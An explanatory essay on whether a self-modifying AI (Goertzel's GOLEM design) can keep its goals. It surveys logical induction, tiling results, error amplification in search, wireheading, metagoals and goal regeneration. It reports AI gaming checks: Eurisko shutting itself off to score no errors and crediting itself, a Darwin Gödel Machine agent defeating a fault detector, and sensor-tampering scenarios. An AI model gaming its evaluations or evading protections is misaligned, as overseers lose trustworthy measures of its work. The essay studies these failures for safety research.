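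*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) described an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time. It treats each probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. It sets these prices so that no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. For example, if a computer program only ever produces outputs in a certain range, the algorithm learns this in a timely manner. A Predictor needs to recognize such patterns in candidates that it can't run to the end.

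The algorithm also learns accurate beliefs about its own current beliefs without the usual paradoxes, and learns to trust its future beliefs more than its current ones. Roughly, if it learned that it would later give a statement a probability of 90%, it would now give that statement about 90% or more. This trust is a probabilistic counterpart of "if T proves S, then S", which T cannot prove in general.

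The result doesn't give GOLEM a usable Predictor. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledged that their algorithm uses resources inefficiently and does not make decisions. Its guarantees hold only in the long run, and the bounds on how long that takes are poor, whereas GOLEM needs a good estimate before it installs the next program. The algorithm also learns to trust its own later beliefs, but GOLEM must decide whether to trust a different program, which could have accurate beliefs and still pursue a different goal.

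Demski and colleagues studied goals and decisions more directly, and sketched proofs that certain agents that maximize expected utility never strictly prefer to modify themselves. These agents follow updateless decision theory, which means they take the action they would have wanted to commit to before learning which situation they were in. In the simplest result, an agent chooses its responses to all possible situations at once. Demski and colleagues found this result unsatisfying because such an agent never has to trust a later decision that it cannot predict.

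A more realistic theorem covers an agent that chooses one response at a time, but it needs strong assumptions. Each self-modification can change only one response and can't force another modification. The agent also has to know how good its later choice will be without knowing what it will choose, which the authors compared to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. They admitted that this nearly violates the constraint of Vingean reflection. The theorem also allows the agent to modify itself when the change looks exactly as good as staying the same.

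Demski and colleagues hoped to combine their approach with logical induction but had not found a satisfactory way to do so. One difficulty is that a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, which makes them a bad basis for commitments. An undated research note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, relaxes the assumption about later choices by allowing the agent some error in estimating how good they will be. As a result, a self-modification can look better than every alternative by up to the size of that error. This problem goes away only if the error shrinks to zero as the agent learns, for all the self-modifications it might consider.

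Prediction errors would affect GOLEM's expected scores just as directly. In the earlier example where losing the fixed parts scored −1, the cautious program's expected score was only 0.04 higher than the reckless program's, so an error of 0.05 in the reckless program's favor would have reversed the choice.

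## How the fixed parts can fail, and what Goertzel proposed later

GOLEM's Searcher may compare millions of programs. The more it compares, the more likely it is that the winner came first because of an error in its score.

### Why harder search magnifies errors

Suppose the Searcher finds 1,000 equally good programs, and each score contains a random error from a normal distribution with an average of zero. The Metaprogram installs the program with the highest score, which is the one with the largest error in its favor. On average, that program is overrated by about 3.2 standard deviations. The figure would be about 1.5 with ten candidates and 4.9 with a million.

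This does no harm if the programs are equal. If their true quality varies as much as the errors do, the winner among 1,000 scores about 4.6 above average, but only half of that lead reflects better quality. Search still helps, though less than the scores suggest. If large errors are more common than large improvements, a long search mostly finds programs with mistakenly high scores, such as ones that damage the fixed parts in a way the Predictor misses. Scoring the winner again would expose random errors, but not a systematic error in the fixed Goal Evaluator, which would recur every time.

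Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, calculated how much an agent that can rewrite itself can lose through different kinds of error. In their model, the agent earns up to 1 point per step and discounts each later step by a factor γ. With γ = 0.9, it can expect at most 1/(1−γ) = 10 points. If it always chooses the best action according to its utility function, but that function is wrong by up to ε = 0.01, it loses at most 2ε/(1−γ) = 0.2 points, however long it runs.

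If the utility function is right but the agent's choices can fall short of the best by ε, the worst-case loss instead grows exponentially. After t steps it is ε/γ^(t−1), up to the maximum of 10. This is about 0.03 after ten steps and 1.7 after fifty, and by step 67 the agent can lose everything. The agent discounts the future, so a rewrite that will ruin it in 66 steps counts as a loss of less than 0.01 today.

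The 0.2 limit assumes that the Goal Evaluator's error is small for every possible future, and nobody could promise that for futures the builders never imagined. The exponential loss threatens an adaptive GOLEM more than a fixed one, because the fixed one uses the same Goal Evaluator in every round. Tětek and colleagues assumed unlimited self-modification and stressed that their result is a worst case that not every such agent will reach.

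A changing world adds further errors. Goertzel considered it harder to update a goal without losing its spirit than to preserve a fixed one, and GOLEM makes this worse because its fixed Goal Evaluator has to score futures that a replaceable Predictor describes. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy discussed such "ontological crises" in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (2014). In these crises, an agent revises its picture of what the world contains and its old reward function no longer fits. For example, a new Predictor might describe water as a mixture of ten thousand compounds, while the Goal Evaluator still requires a single chlorine reading.

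Goertzel suggested updating the goal according to people's combined wishes. The Operating Program could then also raise its score by changing what people want, which may be easier than satisfying their existing wishes.

### Why a good record can mislead the Tester

Some Predictors will do well in backtesting by luck. A Predictor that guesses at random has a 1 in 4,096 chance of answering twelve yes-or-no questions correctly. Among 100,000 such Predictors, about 24 would have a perfect record. The builders can reduce this problem by using more data or by holding some back until the search is over.

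More data about the past doesn't help with new kinds of program, and as GOLEM's programs become more capable, they create more conditions that have never occurred.

The record also understates the most important risk, which is that a replacement destroys GOLEM's fixed parts. GOLEM can run the Tester only if those parts have survived, so the Historical Repository contains no case in which it lost them. Suppose each replacement has a 1% chance of destroying them. A Predictor that correctly estimates this risk gives GOLEM a 37% chance of surviving the last hundred replacements, while one that estimates zero risk gives it 100%. The second Predictor fits the record 2.7 times better, so backtesting favors it. The builders could add simulated failures to the record, but they would have to decide how likely those failures are.

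Goertzel has since dealt with a small, practical version of this problem. In *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER* (2026), he told the podcast host Liron Shapira about OmegaClaw, which combines a language model with symbolic memory and can rewrite its own code while it runs. OmegaClaw agents sometimes disabled themselves this way, so they now try each change on a clone first. This tests the new program itself, but only its behavior during the trial. The rewrite that deleted the laboratory comparison in the water example would probably pass, because it does no harm until a solvent leaks.

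### Wireheading without touching the fixed parts

Tim Tyler, a commenter on the 2010 post, wrote that the first thing to prove about such a system is that it won't wirehead. Wireheading means raising the measured score by tampering with the measurement instead of achieving the goal. The term comes from 1950s experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains and lost interest in food and water. Goertzel replied that GOLEM could wirehead only by modifying its meta-architecture or its Goal Evaluator. Proving that neither changes would therefore rule out wireheading.

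Everitt and colleagues explained when an agent has reason to leave its goal alone. They imagined a chess-playing agent that discovers a bug in its text interface that lets one command replace its utility function with a function that always returns 1, the highest possible value. The agent would send the command if it judged the future by whatever utility function it would have later. If it used its current utility function and foresaw that the command would make it stop trying to win games, it wouldn't send it. They proved that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of its modifications and judges the future by its current utility function.

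GOLEM meets the second condition as long as its Goal Evaluator stays in place, but how well it meets the first depends on its Predictor. The proof also assumes that the agent always takes the best action according to its beliefs, an assumption that Tětek and colleagues relaxed. Everitt and colleagues added that an agent satisfying the proof's assumptions needs no penalty for self-modification, and that a penalty could block useful changes such as faster code. A perfect GOLEM might therefore not need its preservation subgoal, but a real one would need it as a safety margin.

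Goertzel's reply to Tyler assumes that wireheading requires a change to the fixed parts. But an agent can also wirehead by tampering with the information that reaches those parts. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) studies agents with a "delusion box" that lets them control their own inputs. The box undermined agents that sought reward, a goal or accurate predictions, and only the agent that sought knowledge behaved as expected.

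GOLEM has some protection against sensor tampering, because its Goal Evaluator scores predicted states of the world, not sensor readings. Suppose an Operating Program would put the chlorine sensor in a bucket of clean water. An accurate Predictor would forecast unsafe tap water along with a reassuring reading, and the Goal Evaluator would give that future a low score.

However, the Tester can check forecasts only against the Historical Repository's records of the water. Whenever the records are wrong, a Predictor that forecasts the records will do better than one that forecasts the water itself. Once the Metaprogram installs such a Predictor, "safe water" in its forecasts may mean only that the records will show safe water. The program with the bucket then gets a top score, even though every fixed part is intact. A proof of invariance would rule this out only if the builders could also show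 that the records stay accurate.

Yampolskiy objected more broadly to the idea that rational agents will avoid wireheading. He argued that if an agent judges its self-modifications with 99% accuracy, one in a hundred will be a mistake, and that a superintelligent machine, which makes trillions of decisions per second, would therefore go astray as soon as someone turned it on. This exaggerates the danger, because few of those decisions would be self-modifications and the agent could avoid modifying itself when unsure. But he was right that foreseeing the effects of a change is much harder than the usual examples suggest.

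### Fixed evaluation in real systems

Eurisko, a much simpler system that Douglas Lenat developed in the late 1970s, offers practical evidence. It could change its own heuristics and goals. Yampolskiy recounts that it once changed its rules to value making no errors as highly as making discoveries, and then shut itself off for the night, since an idle program makes no errors. On another occasion, one of its rules searched for highly rated rules and listed itself as one of their proposers, which earned it a very high rating.

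Lenat's solution was to separate the code for the reward function from the code that Eurisko could modify, which is also GOLEM's basic idea. Yampolskiy thought this was likely to work for systems below human intelligence but to backfire with superintelligent ones, which might break the protection, get a third party to break it, or put pressure on their designers. Protecting the evaluation code may also not be enough, because the self-crediting rule got its rating by changing a record.

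The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, has a fixed outer loop comparable to GOLEM's. It keeps an archive of coding agents that all use the same unchanging language model. In each round, a fixed procedure picks an agent, and that agent edits its own code. The procedure then tests the new version on programming problems and adds it to the archive if it still works. The best agent's success rate rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, which tests the ability to fix faults in real software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. Zhang and colleagues also reported that one agent passed a check by defeating the detection method instead of correcting the fault.

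These results show that a system can improve a lot inside a fixed loop. They provide less evidence about whether GOLEM would keep its goals, because the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each candidate by running it. Such testing is reasonable for a coding agent in an isolated environment, but GOLEM has to predict what a program will do before giving it control of something like a water supply.

*Hyperagents* (2026) describes a successor with fewer fixed parts. In the earlier design, a handcrafted step generated the instructions for each self-modification. An agent that codes better is also better at rewriting itself, so improvements in coding could compound, but other skills don't necessarily help in this way. A hyperagent combines the part that performs the task and the part that modifies the agent in a single editable program, so it can also change how it improves itself. GOLEM's builders would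 be similarly tempted to make the Metaprogram replaceable if it held back the rest of the system.

### Goertzel's case against fixed parts

Goertzel later came to doubt that fixed parts would work. In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024), he considered making part of an AI system immutable, adding guardrails, and having AI systems guard or watch one another. He had a "strong feeling" that none of these would be viable for AGI at or above the human level.

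He argued that a system's adaptable parts will often find ways around its immutable ones. Immutability is also unrealistic when a system can get others to change the parts it can't change itself, whether by asking, bribing or negotiating. Human goals are ambiguous and keep evolving, so a precise copy of them may not be coherent. Guardians help only if they have suitable motives.

GOLEM relies on immutable parts and on a guardian, the Goal Evaluator, so these objections apply to it. The point about bribery challenges the 2010 assumption that no one interferes with the hardware. However, Goertzel stated his reasons only briefly. The first also counts against his alternative, since a system that can work around a fixed component might also work around a goal.

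That alternative was a metagoal, a goal about how the system's other goals may change. In its simplest form, it requires that

d(G(t+N), G(t)) < c × d(G(t), G(t−N)), with c < 1.

Here G(t) is the system's goal at time t, N is the length of a round, and d measures how different two goals are. Each change must be at most c times the size of the previous one, where c is less than 1. If c is 0.8 and one change has size 1, the change ten rounds later has size at most 0.11. This first version keeps the metagoal and d fixed, but Goertzel later proposed versions in which they can change too.

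### Why a stable goal need not be the original one

The metagoal makes successive changes to the goal smaller, but the goal can still end up far from where it started. If the first change has size 1 and c is 0.8, the changes can add up to 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5, so the goal may settle five times as far from its starting point as the first change took it. With c = 0.95, it may settle 20 times as far away.

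Goertzel supported the metagoal with the contraction mapping theorem. Under this theorem, if a process always brings any two points closer together by at least a fixed factor, repeating it leads to the same final point from any starting point. Applied to goals, this would be alarming, because a system told to keep the town's water safe and one told to sell as much water as possible would end up with the same goal, and at least one would have lost its original one.

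Fortunately, the metagoal doesn't imply this. It limits successive changes within one system, whereas the theorem requires two different systems to move closer together. Two systems can both obey the metagoal and settle on different goals. But this means the theorem doesn't apply, so Goertzel's argument for a unique stable outcome fails.

He also expected random disturbances to keep the changes from shrinking to zero, leaving a small, steady "tremor". Because the metagoal compares each goal only with the one before it, nothing pulls the system back toward its first goal. If each round moves the goal by 0.01 in a random direction, after 10,000 rounds it will typically be about 1 away from where it started. The builders could measure distance from the original goal instead, but they would need to preserve a copy of it, which would be another fixed part.

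Goertzel had recognized in 2020 that convergence offers limited reassurance. He compared a series of self-improving goals to the steps in drawing a Koch snowflake, a fractal curve. The first few shapes differ noticeably, but the hundredth and hundred-and-first are almost identical. A system late in such a series might barely change its goals, but those goals need not resemble the human goals it started with.

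In the 2024 paper, he listed seven ways the metagoal could fail, including rare catastrophes, a poor measure of distance, and self-modifications that gradually weaken its influence. He wanted to bias a system's development rather than guarantee the outcome. In the 2026 debate with Shapira, he said he had convinced himself mathematically that sufficiently capable systems can keep their goals, partly because they could simulate the effects of a change before making it. He had not found a way to prove this for systems barely at the human level. The metagoal allows the largest changes in the earliest rounds, when a system is least able to foresee their effects.

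### Goals that regrow after damage

In July 2026 Goertzel proposed that a goal should be able to recover from damage. He wrote that if someone deletes the statement of a goal from most current AI systems, nothing brings it back. A person's honesty, by contrast, is also present in their habits, memories and relationships, and could regrow from them. Goertzel calls a goal "possessed" if the system's ordinary activity regenerates it and restores its control over behavior. By this standard GOLEM does not clearly possess its goal, since nothing in the design would rebuild a lost Goal Evaluator.

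Goertzel proposed a measure of how far a system is from holding its goal securely. Normal thinking and repair should lower this measure, and damage should raise it only in proportion to its severity. In OpenCog Hyperon, the measure would be based on the number of missing memories and broken links around each core value. Repair rules would reconstruct a deleted value from the memories it was learned from, or reconnect one that no longer affected decisions.

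According to Goertzel, a system must both vet changes and repair damage to keep its values. A system with perfect vetting but no repair slowly loses them through forgetting, data corruption and quiet tampering, because none of these go through vetting. A single large unvetted change can also destroy a value along with everything that even a perfect repair process could restore it from.

Suppose, for example, that each modification raises the dial by 0.1, and repair removes half of the total before the next one. The dial reads 0.1 after the first modification, 0.15 after the second and 0.175 after the third, and it never goes above 0.2. If repair removes only a tenth, the limit is 1, and without repair there is no limit. Vetting should therefore account for how much damage is still unrepaired, and a longer recovery period makes larger changes safe.

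Fixed elements remain in Goertzel's newer plans. He wanted the repair process to have a guaranteed minimum of computing resources, because an attacker could otherwise destroy a goal by depriving the process of them. In *Seeding RSI Toward ASI* (2026), Goertzel proposed a loop in which AI agents add one new mechanism at a time, test it, and keep or reject it. Some tests would stay hidden until the new code was frozen, which would make a lucky or rigged success less likely. In one planned test environment, a deterministic policy engine would decide what is permitted, and the learned parts could not override it. The full set of tests did not yet exist.

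The regeneration proposal was also untested. Goertzel said that a longer paper contained the theorems and proofs, and that experiments would follow "soon". He planned to test how much damage copies of a system could recover from, but had reported no results. He believed that OmegaClaw agents could already possess goals, because their goals pervade their long-term memory.

An anecdote gives some reason to doubt that a system can reliably monitor its own condition. In *Wild Times in the AGI Lab* (2026), Goertzel described an OmegaClaw agent that reviewed its beliefs about itself but missed several inflated ones, which a colleague's questions then exposed. This is weak evidence, because the account came from the agent and contained inconsistent figures. But the agent sensibly concluded that it should schedule checks that don't depend on its noticing a problem.

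A reader of the July post pointed out that the dial measures movement away from the current goal without distinguishing damage from a justified revision. The repair rules could therefore treat a correction to a deeply held value as damage and restore the old goal. In the water example, engineers might add a solvent limit to the safety standard, and the repair rules might then rebuild the old standard from years of memories about chlorine. Goertzel's design partly addresses this by requiring a map from old structures to new ones whenever a modification changes something a value depends on. The repair rules can use the map to find where to attach a value, but someone still has to decide whether the revision is justified. Another reader of Goertzel's post noted that repairing one value may damage others, so a system with several values may have no earlier state it can fully return to.
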